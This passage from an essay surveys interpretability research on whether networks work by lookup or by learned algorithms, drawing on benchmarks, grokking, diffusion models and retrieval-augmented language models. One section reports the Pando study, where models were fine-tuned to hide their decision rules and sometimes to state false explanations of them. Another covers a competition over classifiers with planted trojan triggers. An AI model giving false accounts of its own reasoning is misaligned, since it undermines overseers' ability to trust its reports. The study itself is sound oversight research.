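Casper's second network is a small transformer that takes two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and outputs 0 or 1. He trained it on half of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it got about 97% of the other half right. He labelled the pairs with a rule that combined three inequalities with a remainder from a division. In a grid with one row for each value of the first number, the labels form curved regions crossed by irregular horizontal bars.

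In *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023) explained most of what this network does but could not recover the rule. They found that it computes two scores, each the sum of a learned number for the first input and a learned number for the second, and answers 1 only if both scores pass a threshold. Performance stayed at about 94% when they scrubbed everything this account treats as irrelevant. They argued that the network had memorised the training pairs in compressed form and interpolated the rest, so its weights did not contain the rule.

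Casper accepted the solution "with an asterisk". He said the network labels points by interpolating from nearby ones, and warned against assuming that networks contain neat programs. If he is right, this network is closer to nearest-neighbour lookup than the image classifier is, though he didn't intend that.

A later LessWrong post, *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge 2*, disputes this. It argues that the network has a coherent algorithm, which builds each row of the grid from a few simple operations such as "make the whole row 1" and "make the right-hand part 0". Adding up four of the network's 1,024 middle units reproduced 98.7% of its answers. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had also expected to find nothing interesting in the eight attention heads, and fixing them all at their average behaviour left 92.9% of the network's answers unchanged. The post disagrees, reporting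 that leaving one particular head free raised the figure to 97.1%.

The post did not independently validate the proposed mechanism, and its author later suggested that both accounts could be partly right. The network may combine row patterns but use something like interpolation to decide where each row changes from 0 to 1.

An explicit lookup over the training pairs could help settle this. Neighbouring rows can have quite different labels because of the bars, so a lookup using ordinary distance on the grid would often copy from the wrong row. Yet the network handles the bars well and makes its mistakes near the curved boundaries. If it works by lookup, its similarity measure must treat pairs with the same first number as much closer than other pairs. We could build a lookup with that kind of measure, without using the network, and check whether it makes the same mistakes.

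### A network that computes a hash

Casper chose the rule in both of his challenges, but training produced the mechanism. *Can you reverse engineer our neural network?* describes a puzzle network for which the trading firm Jane Street instead designed every weight by hand. The network takes a short text and computes its MD5 hash, a scrambled 16-byte code that is easy to calculate but hard to reverse. It outputs 1 if the hash equals a stored code and 0 otherwise.

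A university student named Alex solved it. He soon worked out the last two layers, which compare each byte *v* of the computed code with the stored byte *s* using

$$\text{ReLU}(v-s-1)-2\,\text{ReLU}(v-s)+\text{ReLU}(v-s+1)$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. For whole numbers, the result is 1 if *v* = *s* and 0 otherwise. The output unit adds up the sixteen results and subtracts 15, so it gives 1 only if all the bytes match. This part of the network is a lookup with one stored entry and no tolerance for near misses.

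The rest was much harder. Alex traced connections for hours, then simplified the network from about 2 million nodes to 75,000 and gave it to automatic solvers, which never finished. He made progress when he asked what sort of function a puzzle designer would choose. The layer widths repeated 32 times, which suggested a hash function, so he compared the network's activations with several common hashes and found that MD5 matched. He could then match the units to MD5's variables in enough detail to find a bug that Jane Street hadn't known about. He still couldn't run the hash backwards, so he found the password, two English words, by trying combinations from a long word list.

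Tracing the network from the bottom up failed to find the mechanism, but a good guess found it, and the guess was then easy to check. The same might be true of lookup. A researcher can look for a match state, but may never think to do so without already suspecting that the model works by lookup.

### Programs compiled into weights

We can't judge how reliable a method is from a single puzzle, so researchers began building more networks with known mechanisms. In 2023 David Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer.

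For a program that reports what share of the letters so far are "x", Tracr reserves one coordinate of the activations and sets a layer's weights so that the layer writes 1 there if the current letter is "x" and 0 otherwise. An attention head then gives equal weight to every letter so far and writes the average of that coordinate into another reserved coordinate. After "xaxx", the result is 3/4. Every weight has a known purpose, but the network is far tidier than one produced by training.

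In 2024, Rohan Gupta and colleagues introduced InterpBench, which was meant to be more realistic. Its networks are semi-synthetic, meaning that their weights are learned by gradient descent but they are trained to follow a given circuit. Each network has to give correct answers and respond to interchange interventions as the program would. Its answer must also stay the same when activations outside the circuit are replaced with those from another input.

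*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) includes a network of this kind in a larger benchmark. The network completes sentences such as the earlier one about John and Mary, and its circuit is known. Each method tested assigns an importance to every connection. The score is the probability that a connection inside the circuit gets a higher importance than one outside it, so guessing should give about 0.5.

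For ordinary language models, where no circuit is known for certain, Mueller and colleagues used a measure based on outputs. They isolated the connections that a method ranked highest and measured how far the result was from the full model's behaviour, averaged over circuits of different sizes:

| Method | Finding the known circuit (higher is better) | Distance from GPT-2's behaviour (lower is better) | Distance from Qwen-2.5's behaviour (lower is better) |
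|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching, gradients averaged over several activation values | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Attribution patching, one gradient | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Attribution patching, gradients averaged over several inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes (compares activations, without intervening) | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| Exact patching, one connection at a time | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
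| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Exact patching is the path patching described earlier, applied to each connection in turn. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effects of all the connections at once. Surprisingly, the estimates found the known circuit much better than the exact measurements did. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching did worse because it is slow, so they could run it on fewer examples. Exact patching also tests each connection separately, so it can miss the effect of removing several together.

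On GPT-2, however, exact patching had the best score, so someone who relied on the outputs would have recommended it, even though it did worse than a random ranking on the network whose circuit is known. This shows that a method can do very well on one measure and fail on the other. It doesn't show that exact patching is a bad method in general, because the comparison used only one built network.

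Mueller and colleagues also compared ways of finding where a model represents a particular quantity. One such quantity was the position of the right answer in the list when the language model Gemma 2 answered multiple-choice questions. Directions learned by training on the proposed algorithm predicted the results of transplants 79% of the time, averaged over layers, compared with 56% for selected individual units and 48% for selected sparse autoencoder entries. Across the benchmark, autoencoder entries were generally no better than units.

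All the methods did poorly at finding a "carry the one" step in two-digit addition. The methods may have missed it, or the models may have no such step. Claude 3.5 Haiku, as we saw, described carrying the one when it had partly used something like a lookup table. When we don't know the true mechanism, we can't tell from a low score whether the method is bad or the hypothesis is wrong.

### When the score prefers the worse circuit

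A better search method won't help if the score used to choose between explanations is wrong. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested that score. They took ten InterpBench circuits and four circuits that researchers had identified in language models, and made altered versions of the same size by swapping some connections for others. For each pair of circuits, they compared the usual faithfulness score, which measures how closely the isolated circuit's output probabilities match the full model's, with how often the circuit gave the full model's answer on new prompts. They called a pair *misranked* if the circuit with the better score gave the full model's answer less often.

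With resampling, the score misranked between 0.7% and 16.3% of pairs of altered circuits, depending on the task. The score did much worse when the researchers set the missing activations to zero. On a task that compares years, the misranking rate rose from 4.4% to 53.4%. On one InterpBench task, the score with zeros ranked an altered circuit above the known one in 71.7% of comparisons, and those altered circuits matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average.

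Geng and colleagues blame *context distortion*. Isolating a circuit involves replacing activations in the rest of the network, which changes the inputs to the circuit's parts. A circuit can score well because it happens to be robust to these replacements. As evidence, they selected 100 persistent misrankings and reversed 96 of them by restoring some of the full model's signals.

The problem also occurs with circuits that automatic search methods find. For four such methods on language models, the worse of two circuits scored higher in 13.2–24.4% of pairs, even with resampling. These figures don't directly measure how often a false mechanism scores higher, because the second measurement also depends on answers and also replaces the rest of the network with resampled activations. But a circuit that doesn't reproduce the model's answers is a poor candidate for the mechanism that produces them.

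### Looking inside compared with asking

An interpretability method should also tell us something that we couldn't learn with less effort without looking inside the model. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues) tested this with 720 versions of a small language model, each fine-tuned to follow a hidden decision rule. For example, a model might receive ten facts about a car, such as its colour, price and horsepower, and advise on buying it using a rule that depends on only one to four of them. The researchers trained some models to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a confident but false explanation, and some to give only the answer.

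A second language model saw ten of the first model's decisions, with or without the output of one tool, and wrote down what it thought the rule was. A third applied that rule to 90 new cases. The table shows how often the predictions matched the model's decisions:

| Information used | No explanation trained | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
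| Also the model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Also relevance patching, a gradient method | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Also sparse autoencoder entries | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Also circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| The most similar of the ten decisions, copied | 65.1% | 64.7% | 66.0% |

If the model's explanation was true, asking for it worked better than any internal tool. Otherwise relevance patching helped by about four percentage points, and sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. (The last row uses lookup to predict the models from outside. None of the 720 models was built to work by lookup.)

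Zhong and colleagues investigated why most of the tools failed. Whether a fact mattered to the decision accounted for more than half of the variation in relevance patching's scores, but the scores from a tool that translates middle-layer activations into words depended mostly on which fact it was. Like the label "French detector", a tool's report that a model represents a car's colour may therefore be correct but incomplete, because it doesn't reveal that the colour has no effect on the model's advice.

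The result may somewhat understate how well sparse autoencoders can work. The researchers used public dictionaries, which other people had trained before these models learned their hidden rules, so the dictionaries may have had no entries suited to the new decisions.

### Models with a few hundred weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, sets a stricter standard. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of models with between 8 and 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. To count as an explanation, an analysis has to estimate the model's accuracy from its weights, rather than by running it on many examples and counting the mistakes. The estimate should be at least as precise as that method would give with the same amount of computing.

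ARC managed this for a model with ten weights that handles lists of two numbers. They worked out how the output depends on the inputs in each of a few regions, and used this to estimate that the model errs about once in 13,000 cases, very close to the measured rate. They believe they more or less understand a model with 32 weights. They have not fully understood the next model they studied in depth, which has 432 weights, handles lists of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time.

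ARC did make some progress on the larger model. One of its units keeps track of the largest number so far, and others approximately track the largest number when one item is left out. The smallest of these leave-one-out maxima is the second-largest number in the list, which is what the task requires. For the list 3, 9, 5, leaving out each number in turn gives maxima of 9, 5 and 9, the smallest of which is 5. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time.

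But the handmade network has 22 middle units and the trained one has 16, and ARC could not match most of the units between the two. Eleven of the trained model's units have mostly dense connections that the analysis doesn't explain. So ARC found a good algorithm for the task and evidence that the model uses parts of it, but did not fully explain how the model gets its answers.

Many useful explanations would fail ARC's standard, so failing it doesn't mean we understand nothing about a model. The standard would still be a good test of the claim that a network works by lookup. If a network copies its answers from the nearest stored examples, we should be able to estimate its accuracy from the stored examples and the similarity measure, including on inputs far from anything stored.

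### Are built networks too clean?

One objection is that these networks are too small or tidy for the results to carry over to real language models. Casper shares some of this concern. He thinks interpretability research has relied too heavily on toy problems and hand-picked tasks, and he called his own two challenges completely toy. A commenter replied that toy problems take few resources, are open to more people, and let researchers work on one difficulty at a time, and that methods that don't scale can be discarded later.

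Zhong and colleagues argue that their negative results are informative because the setting was favourable. If a tool can't find a rule based on four facts, it is unlikely to uncover a more complicated hidden objective. ARC similarly argue that understanding their tiny models is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a large language model, because large language models can do the same tasks.

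The objection applies most strongly to successes. Finding one template among 200 units gives little reason to expect the same steps to work on a model with billions of weights. A method's failure on a built network is better evidence that it would fail on a larger model, provided the built network is easier to interpret in every way that matters. Jane Street's network doesn't meet that condition, because its designers deliberately made it hard to reverse-engineer. A tiny artificial task may also lack the patterns in language that sparse autoencoders rely on.

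One compromise is to plant a known flaw in a realistic network. After Casper's first two challenges, he and his colleagues ran a competition using an image classifier with hidden *trojans*, triggers that make it misclassify a picture. Entrants produced images to help people identify each trigger from eight options. With the best earlier method, people had picked the right trigger 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* lists four successful entries in the competition, which ended in March 2024, and one of them set a new record. The researchers know the flaw but not the rest of the mechanism, so the test can show whether a method finds the flaw, but not whether it explains the network.

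### The missing test

None of these tests uses a network that searches a large store of examples and copies their answers. Casper's image classifier appears to be the closest published case, and it stores one image. Yet a network that does nearest-neighbour lookup would be easy to build. Give it one middle unit for each stored example *x*ᵢ, with the example's numbers as the unit's weights, and let the output be

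$$\hat y(x)=\frac{\sum_i y_i\,e^{\,x\cdot x_i/h^2}}{\sum_i e^{\,x\cdot x_i/h^2}}$$

If the stored examples, viewed as vectors, all have the same length, this is exactly the blended lookup from the first section with the bell-shaped kernel. For a given query *x*, the squared distance to *x*ᵢ is then a constant minus 2*x*·*x*ᵢ, and the constant cancels when we divide.

This version would probably be too easy, because anyone could read the examples off the weights. A harder version could follow InterpBench and use training to spread the lookup over an ordinary-looking network. The training would require the network to respond as a lookup should when the match state from one input is copied into its run on another. For comparison, the researchers would train a second network of the same size to follow a general rule, and choose the stored examples so that both networks gave the same answers on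 familiar inputs.

The researchers would then give the investigators both networks without saying which was which. The investigators would have to identify the lookup network, name the stored examples behind particular answers, and predict how each network responds to inputs unlike any stored example. A guess would identify the right network half the time, so the researchers would need several pairs. With ten pairs, the chance of guessing every one correctly is 1 in 1,024.

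Existing benchmarks mostly test whether a method can find where in a network a computation happens, or which inputs matter to it. A method could do both correctly for the two networks here and still not reveal which one was copying. To pass this test, investigators would have to work out what the important parts do, and whether the network can still give a sensible answer when it has nothing similar to copy.

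## Have real networks turned out to work by lookup?

Nobody has yet run such a blind test for lookup. Researchers have instead taken networks trained in the usual way, written down an explicit lookup, and measured how closely the two agree. They have also built language models that use lookup openly, which shows its benefits and drawbacks.

### Language models and the table of what came next

The simplest lookup for a language model is a plain table. For every stretch of text in the training data, called a *context*, it records which tokens followed and how often:

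$$p(\text{token}\mid\text{context})=\frac{\text{number of times the token follows the context}}{\text{number of times the context occurs}}$$

If "the ship came into the" occurs ten times, followed nine times by "harbour" and once by "night", the table gives "harbour" 90% and "night" 10%. These percentages are the *empirical next-token distribution*. They are a good comparison for a language model's predictions because its training loss is lowest when the two match. A network that could represent any function, trained until its loss was as low as possible, would reproduce the table on every context in its training data.

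Earlier comparisons used shorter contexts. In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (2024), Timothy Nguyen built rules from counts of what follows the last few tokens. A model's top prediction agreed with one of his rules for 79% of contexts in a collection of children's stories and 68% in Wikipedia. But he chose the rule for each context by finding the one closest to the model's prediction, so his figures show that a suitable rule existed, not that anyone could have picked it beforehand.

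In *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, Izzo (2026) used the full table and larger models (the Pythia family, with 70 million to 12 billion weights). He measured disagreement by *total variation*, the amount of probability that must move to turn one prediction into the other. If the table gives 90% and 10% and the model gives 80% and 20%, the distance is 0.1, out of a maximum of 1.

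Most long contexts occur only once in the training data, so a random sample would have included few repeated ones. Izzo instead sampled from groups of contexts with different lengths and frequencies, about 84,000 contexts of 1 to 64 tokens in all. For 20% of them the distance was at most 0.0056, which is almost perfect agreement. Because of how he chose the sample, the 20% is not an estimate for ordinary text. Agreement generally improved with model size and further training, although the largest model did worse on single-token contexts. Its developers had set its starting weights incorrectly, which may be why.

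The best matches are mostly boilerplate. In the tenth of the sample where the largest model's predictions were closest to the table's, the median context was 32 tokens long, occurred about 22,000 times and was nearly always followed by the same token. These matches are weak evidence of lookup, because any model that predicts well will give close to 100% probability to such a token, whether or not it uses lookup.

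The disagreements between the model and the table are more informative. In the worst-fitting tenth of contexts, the median context occurred twice. One of them, "there are some pretty serious challenges, like", occurred once, so the table gives 100% to whatever came next. The model spread its probability over many continuations, which is surely the better prediction. Izzo also found rare contexts, such as lines in error reports from computer programs, where the model had probably not memorised the exact text but still gave the single recorded continuation a fair probability, because other texts follow the same format. Both results count against the literal table, but neither rules out a nearest-neighbour lookup, which would also draw on similar passages.

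A stranger group consists of contexts that occur at least 10,000 times and have many different continuations. For example, a fragment of Java code that comes just before a variable name occurs 14,151 times and had a distance of 0.79. A literal table would fit this context easily. Among these frequent contexts, the largest model's fit tended to be worse when the continuations were more varied, with a rank correlation of 0.81 between variety and distance. The fit was better for longer contexts.

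The limits of the last layer don't fully explain why the models differ from the table. That layer can only produce a limited range of predictions because it has fewer dimensions than there are tokens. But when Izzo fitted the best predictions possible under that limit, they came much closer to the table than the models did. (This somewhat understates the limit's effect, since the fit covered only the sampled contexts and the real model has to handle hundreds of billions.) Chance in training doesn't explain everything either. For the larger models he tested, two training runs with different starting weights and data order differed less from each other than either did from the table. The models seem to converge on similar predictions that differ from the table's.

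Izzo also tested whether it matters where a context begins. The training program cuts the text into windows of about 2,000 tokens, and every prediction uses the text from the start of the window up to that point. A network that stored its inputs literally would therefore best predict what follows contexts that begin at the start of a window. Izzo made separate tables for contexts that begin there, one token later and halfway through the window. The models fitted all three about equally well. When he trained a model for 1,000 steps on just two batches of text, it fitted the window-start table much better than the others. So a network can memorise its literal inputs if it is trained on a few of them repeatedly, but ordinary training produced something more general.

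The table has no entry for a new context, so this comparison doesn't cover new text. Izzo notes that a model can use induction heads to continue repetitions it has never seen, which already shows that the table can't fully explain the model's behaviour.

### Image generators as mosaics of training patches

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise. During training, its network learns to estimate a clean picture from a copy with random noise added. To make a new picture, the model starts with pure noise, moves it a little towards the network's estimate, computes a new estimate, and repeats until no noise is left.

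For a finite set of training images *x*ᵢ, we can write down the estimate with the lowest possible training error. If *z* is the noisy picture and *σ* the noise level, it is

$$\hat x(z)=\frac{\sum_i x_i\,e^{-|z-x_i|^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_i e^{-|z-x_i|^2/2\sigma^2}}$$

This is the same blended lookup we used for the weather stations. The store holds the training images, each image is its own answer, and the noise level is the bandwidth. As the noise falls, the bandwidth narrows and the closest image gets nearly all the weight. Moving towards that image raises its weight further, so the process ends on a copy of one training image.

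A perfectly trained diffusion model would therefore be a lookup that produces nothing new. Real ones do produce new images, so they must fall short of the ideal in some useful way. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, traced this to two features of *convolutional* networks. Such a network computes the estimate for each pixel from a limited window around it, and it applies the same weights at every position. Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best estimate that a network with these restrictions could give. For pixel *p*, it is

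$$\hat x_p(z)=\frac{\sum_q c_q\,e^{-|z_p-q|^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_q e^{-|z_p-q|^2/2\sigma^2}}$$

where *z*ₚ is the patch of the noisy picture around that pixel, *q* runs over all patches of that size in the training images, and *c*_q is the colour at the centre of patch *q*. This is again a blended lookup, but each pixel does its own, and distant pixels can end up copying from different training images. Kamb and Ganguli proved that if the process settles, every pixel takes exactly the centre colour of the training patch that its surroundings most resemble. They call the result a patch mosaic.

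Their simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white. Lookup of whole images can only return one of these. With windows of three by three pixels, each pixel takes the majority colour of its window. A picture with broad black and white stripes is stable under this rule, because a white pixel at the edge of a stripe still has six white pixels in its window. A single black pixel on a white background is not stable, because the other eight pixels in its window are white. The number of stable pictures grows exponentially with the size of the image, even though there are only two training images.

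To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave the formula and a trained network the same starting noise and compared the finished pictures pixel by pixel. The table gives the median *r*² (squared correlation) over 100 pictures for some of the combinations they tried. A score of 1 means the two sets of pixel values rise and fall together exactly.

| Training images and network | Lookup of patches from anywhere | Lookup of patches from the same position | Lookup of whole images |
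|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, ResNet | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Small photographs, UNet | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Clothes, UNet | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Faces, UNet | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Small photographs, UNet with attention | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.48 |

ResNet and UNet are two common network designs. On photographs, patches predict the network's pictures far better than whole images do. The score for clothes is less impressive than it looks, because whole-image lookup already reaches 0.80. Patches can come from anywhere, except with faces. Eyes and mouths appear in nearly the same place in every training picture, and the UNet can locate each pixel by its distance to the border.

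The theory also explains the familiar fault of extra limbs. Late in the process the windows are less than about five pixels wide, so a region can turn into a trouser leg regardless of how many legs the picture already has. Both the formula and the trained networks produced trousers with three legs.

Very few interpretability results predict individual outputs this well. The formula meets most of the conditions for a lookup claim with content, because it stores real training patches, uses a plain distance, and can run without the network. The exception is the window size, which Kamb and Ganguli measured on the trained network at each noise level. This leaves little room for fitting, but it means they didn't predict everything in advance. The scores also depend on the number of steps the network takes. With 20 steps instead of 150, the score for the UNet on photographs falls from 0.90 to 0.82,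 and nobody has explained why.

### Why do the windows stay small?

If locality comes from the convolutional design, the theory may not apply to other designs. In *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (2024), Matthew Niedoba and colleagues measured which input pixels affect each output pixel and found signs of locality. Averages over training patches matched the networks' outputs better than the ideal estimate did, except at high noise levels.

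Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, argue that the cause lies in the images. We can see how this might work with two pixels. Let each have a variance of 1 and let *c* be their correlation. Suppose we estimate the clean value of the first pixel by a weighted sum of the two noisy values. The best weight for the second pixel is

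$$\frac{c\,\sigma^2}{(1+\sigma^2)^2-c^2}$$

Adjacent pixels in photographs usually have similar colours. With *c* = 0.9 and a noise variance *σ*² of 1, the second pixel gets a weight of 0.28 and the first pixel's own noisy value gets 0.37. If the pixels are far apart and unrelated, *c* is 0 and so is the second pixel's weight. If *c* stays at 0.9 but the noise variance falls to 0.01, the second pixel's weight drops to 0.04, because the first pixel's own value is now reliable. The best window is therefore small, because distant pixels are only weakly related, and it shrinks as the noise falls. Kamb and Ganguli measured the same pattern, which arises here without any convolution.

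This dispute matters for the lookup claim because, if the windows follow from the images, we can calculate the similarity measure from the training data without examining the trained network.

*Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood, 2026) showed that these rival theories are versions of one formula and differ in how they choose the patches. All of them count a pixel either fully or not at all when comparing patches. Niedoba and colleagues allowed graded weights and adjusted them to match a trained network, which reduced the error of three earlier versions on new images. Adding mirror images and artificial pictures to the store also helped. But the improved similarity measure comes partly from the network it is meant to explain, so a good fit is less surprising.

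Niedoba and colleagues also cite a finding that is hard to explain as simple copying. Diffusion models trained on separate halves of the same collection, with no image in common, can produce nearly identical pictures from the same noise. If a picture depended on particular stored images, replacing them all should have changed it. Patch lookup might still explain the finding, because two large collections of photographs contain very similar small patches, but then no individual training image matters much to the picture produced.

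The theory is weakest for networks with attention, which can relate any part of the picture to any other. Kamb and Ganguli's score drops to 0.77 for these networks, and they found that the networks often turn the mosaic into a recognisable object with a smoother background. No one has explained how the networks do this, or shown that even the convolutional networks compare patches internally. A network that had learned rules about edges and textures might give the same estimates, and we would need interventions like the transplants described earlier to tell the difference.

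### Facts with no pattern to learn

Some tasks seem solvable only by lookup. For example, nothing about the name LeBron James implies that he plays basketball. In 2023, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind published *Fact Finding*, a series of posts on how the language model Pythia 2.8B recalls the sports of 1,500 athletes. Using ablation, they narrowed the recall down to five layers with about 50,000 neurons. Given the tokens of an athlete's name, these layers reliably produced the sport, but the team could not explain how.

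They then argued that a full explanation of the usual kind may not exist. They distinguished *macrofeatures*, which many examples share, from *microfeatures*, which belong to one example or a small cluster. "Has a vertical edge on the left" is a macrofeature of images, and "is Michael Jordan" is a microfeature. In a pure memorisation task, earlier examples help with new ones only by showing which answers are common. If a macrofeature helped to determine the answer, a network could use it to generalise, so the task can have no such macrofeatures.

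The activations inside a network that has memorised such facts can therefore only be arbitrary mixtures of microfeatures. Suppose three neurons give these values, and the network answers "basketball" if the total exceeds 3:

| | LeBron James (basketball) | Michael Jordan (basketball) | Aaron Judge (baseball) | George Brett (baseball) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
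| Neuron 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Every answer is right, but neuron 2 responds most strongly to a baseball player, and the athletes that activate it have nothing meaningful in common. Training found values whose totals give the right answers, and the only complete description of a neuron is its row in the table. On this view, the network is a sum of lookup tables, and we shouldn't expect to find more structure in it than in the list of athletes and sports.

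The DeepMind team point out that we could describe any network as a lookup table on a finite list of inputs. Even an edge detector has a row of values, one for each image. But an edge detector also has a shorter and more useful description, which pure memorisation lacks. Their argument therefore gives a reason why interpretability might fail on the parts of a model that really are lookup tables, but it doesn't show that every network is one.

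The argument is sound for pure memorisation, but few real tasks involve only memorisation. Most English plurals add an "s", but a few, such as "children", have to be memorised. The team call this mixture *memorisation with rules of thumb*. Even recalling athletes' sports isn't quite pure memorisation, because the last token of a name predicts the sport better than chance. The team also accept that other approaches may work, such as asking which training data produced an answer.

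### When stored facts form a map

Facts that are individually arbitrary can still have structure between them. In *Deep Sequence Models Tend to Memorize Geometrically; It Is Unclear Why* (2025), Shahriar Noroozizadeh, Vaishnavh Nagarajan and colleagues trained networks to memorise a graph with many long, separate paths leading out of a central node. The training data contained the individual links and the complete paths to some of the end points. The researchers then asked the networks for the paths to other end points.

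Suppose one path runs from the centre through A1 and A2 to A3. Given A3, the network has to output A1 first. A table of links doesn't pair A1 with A3, so the network would have to search it backwards, from A3 to A2 and from A2 to A1, before it could output A1. Longer paths would require longer chains of internal searches. Such chains are very hard to learn, yet the networks succeeded on paths they had not seen.

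They could do so because they had stored the links as a kind of map rather than a bare table. Nodes on the same path had embeddings that lay close together, even if they never appeared in the same link. To find the first step towards A3, a network then only has to pick the node next to the centre whose embedding is most similar to that of A3, which reduces a task with many steps to a single comparison. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found the map puzzling, since training on links rewards only the links themselves and the map is no more compact than a table.

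If we had tested such a network only on its links, a lookup table would have matched it perfectly, and we would not have expected the network to find any of the new paths. The final comparison resembles a nearest-neighbour search, but the similarity measure contains relations that appear in no single training example. DeepMind's argument doesn't cover this case because it depends on one fact being no help with another, which is true of the athletes but not of links in a connected graph.

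It's less clear how far language models combine facts this way. In 2024, Mikita Balesni and colleagues taught models pairs of invented facts, with the two facts in each pair placed in separate documents. The models could recall each fact, but failed to combine the two unless they wrote out the intermediate step. The graph experiment shows that stored facts can form a useful map, but not that they usually do.

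### From memorised sums to a trigonometric method

A network can also start with a table and replace it. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer on addition modulo 113, in which counting returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all of those right but did very badly on the rest, as a lookup table would. Much later in training, it suddenly began to get the other pairs right. Researchers call this delayed generalisation *grokking*.

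Copying the answers of nearby pairs can't explain the later success. The pairs (40, 50) and (40, 51) are as close as two different pairs can be, but their sums differ, so a lookup by ordinary distance gives the wrong answer, as it does with parity.

Nanda and colleagues found that the network places each number on a circle. It represents *a* by cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number called the frequency. Standard trigonometric identities then give the cosine and sine of the sum:

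$$\cos w(a+b)=\cos wa\,\cos wb-\sin wa\,\sin wb$$

$$\sin w(a+b)=\sin wa\,\cos wb+\cos wa\,\sin wb$$

Each possible answer *c* gets the score cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*), which is highest when *c* is the right answer. One frequency is not enough in practice. With *k* = 1, an answer that is off by 1 scores 0.998, barely below the right answer's 1. With *k* = 41, the same wrong answer scores −0.65, but one that is off by 11 scores 0.998. Adding the two scores gives the right answer 2, the answer off by 1 0.35, and the one off by 11 1.82. The network used five frequencies, which together clearly separate the right answer from all the others. A formula with only these five cosines accounted for about 95% of the variance in the network's scores.

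Interventions during training supported this account. Early on, removing the five frequencies hardly affected the network's performance on the training pairs, because it had memorised them by other means. Later, the same removal reduced that performance more and more, well before the network improved on new pairs. So the trigonometric method developed gradually alongside the memorised answers. The network suddenly improved on new pairs when training, which penalised large weights, removed the memorised answers.

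In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong, Ziming Liu and colleagues found networks that do the sum differently. These networks begin by averaging the points for *a* and *b* on the circle, without multiplying their cosines and sines. The average points in the direction *w*(*a* + *b*)/2, halfway between the two, and its distance from the centre is |cos *w*(*a* − *b*)/2|. If the two points are 170 degrees apart, this distance is only 0.09, so this frequency contributes little to the answer. In the method Nanda and colleagues described, the score doesn't depend on how far apart the numbers are. Even when both methods always give the right answer, we can tell them apart by checking whether the network's scores vary with *a* − *b*.

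Researchers now debate whether these are really two methods. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), Gavin McCracken and colleagues argue that both belong to a more general one, in which each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers. The network combines several such sets until only one number fits them all, much as you can identify a number from its remainders after division by 3, 5 and 7. On any of these accounts, the finished network does not look up stored sums, unless we call two pairs similar whenever they have the same sum, in which case measuring similarity already requires adding.

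### Language models with a lookup attached

In *Generalization through Memorization* (2020), Urvashi Khandelwal, Omer Levy and colleagues added a real nearest-neighbour lookup to a language model. They ran the trained model over its training text and stored its late-layer activations at every position, along with the token that came next. For a new text, their program finds the 1,024 stored positions with the closest activations and weights their next tokens by similarity. It then mixes the result with the model's own prediction:

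$$p=\lambda\,p_{\text{lookup}}+(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{model}}$$

For a collection of Wikipedia articles, the lookup's weight *λ* was 0.25. If the lookup gives "harbour" a probability of 90% and the model gives it 40%, the mixture gives it 52.5%.

The lookup reduced the model's *perplexity* on these articles from 18.65 to 16.12 without any further training. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.) In another experiment, a model trained on 100 million tokens had a perplexity of 19.59. Adding a lookup over 3 billion tokens reduced this to 13.73, better than the 15.17 of a model trained on all 3 billion.

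Adding a lookup made a large difference, even when the store held only text the model had trained on. It should have made little difference if the model had already been doing an equally good lookup over that text. Khandelwal and colleagues then tested whether a network that memorised the training text could provide the same improvement. They trained one without *dropout*, a safeguard against memorisation that randomly switches off units during training, and it learned the text perfectly. Mixing its predictions with the original model's improved perplexity by only 0.1, compared with 1.9 for the lookup on the same test. The lookup seems to work because it judges similarity using the activations of a network that has learned to generalise. The memorising network's activations were less useful for this.

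The store has one entry for every token, 103 million in the main experiment, and the program has to search it for every token it predicts. In *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning* (2024), Shangyi Geng, Wenting Zhao and Alexander Rush found that the lookup helped on tasks that depend mainly on recall but not on those that require combining several pieces of information, and that perfect retrieval did not fix this.

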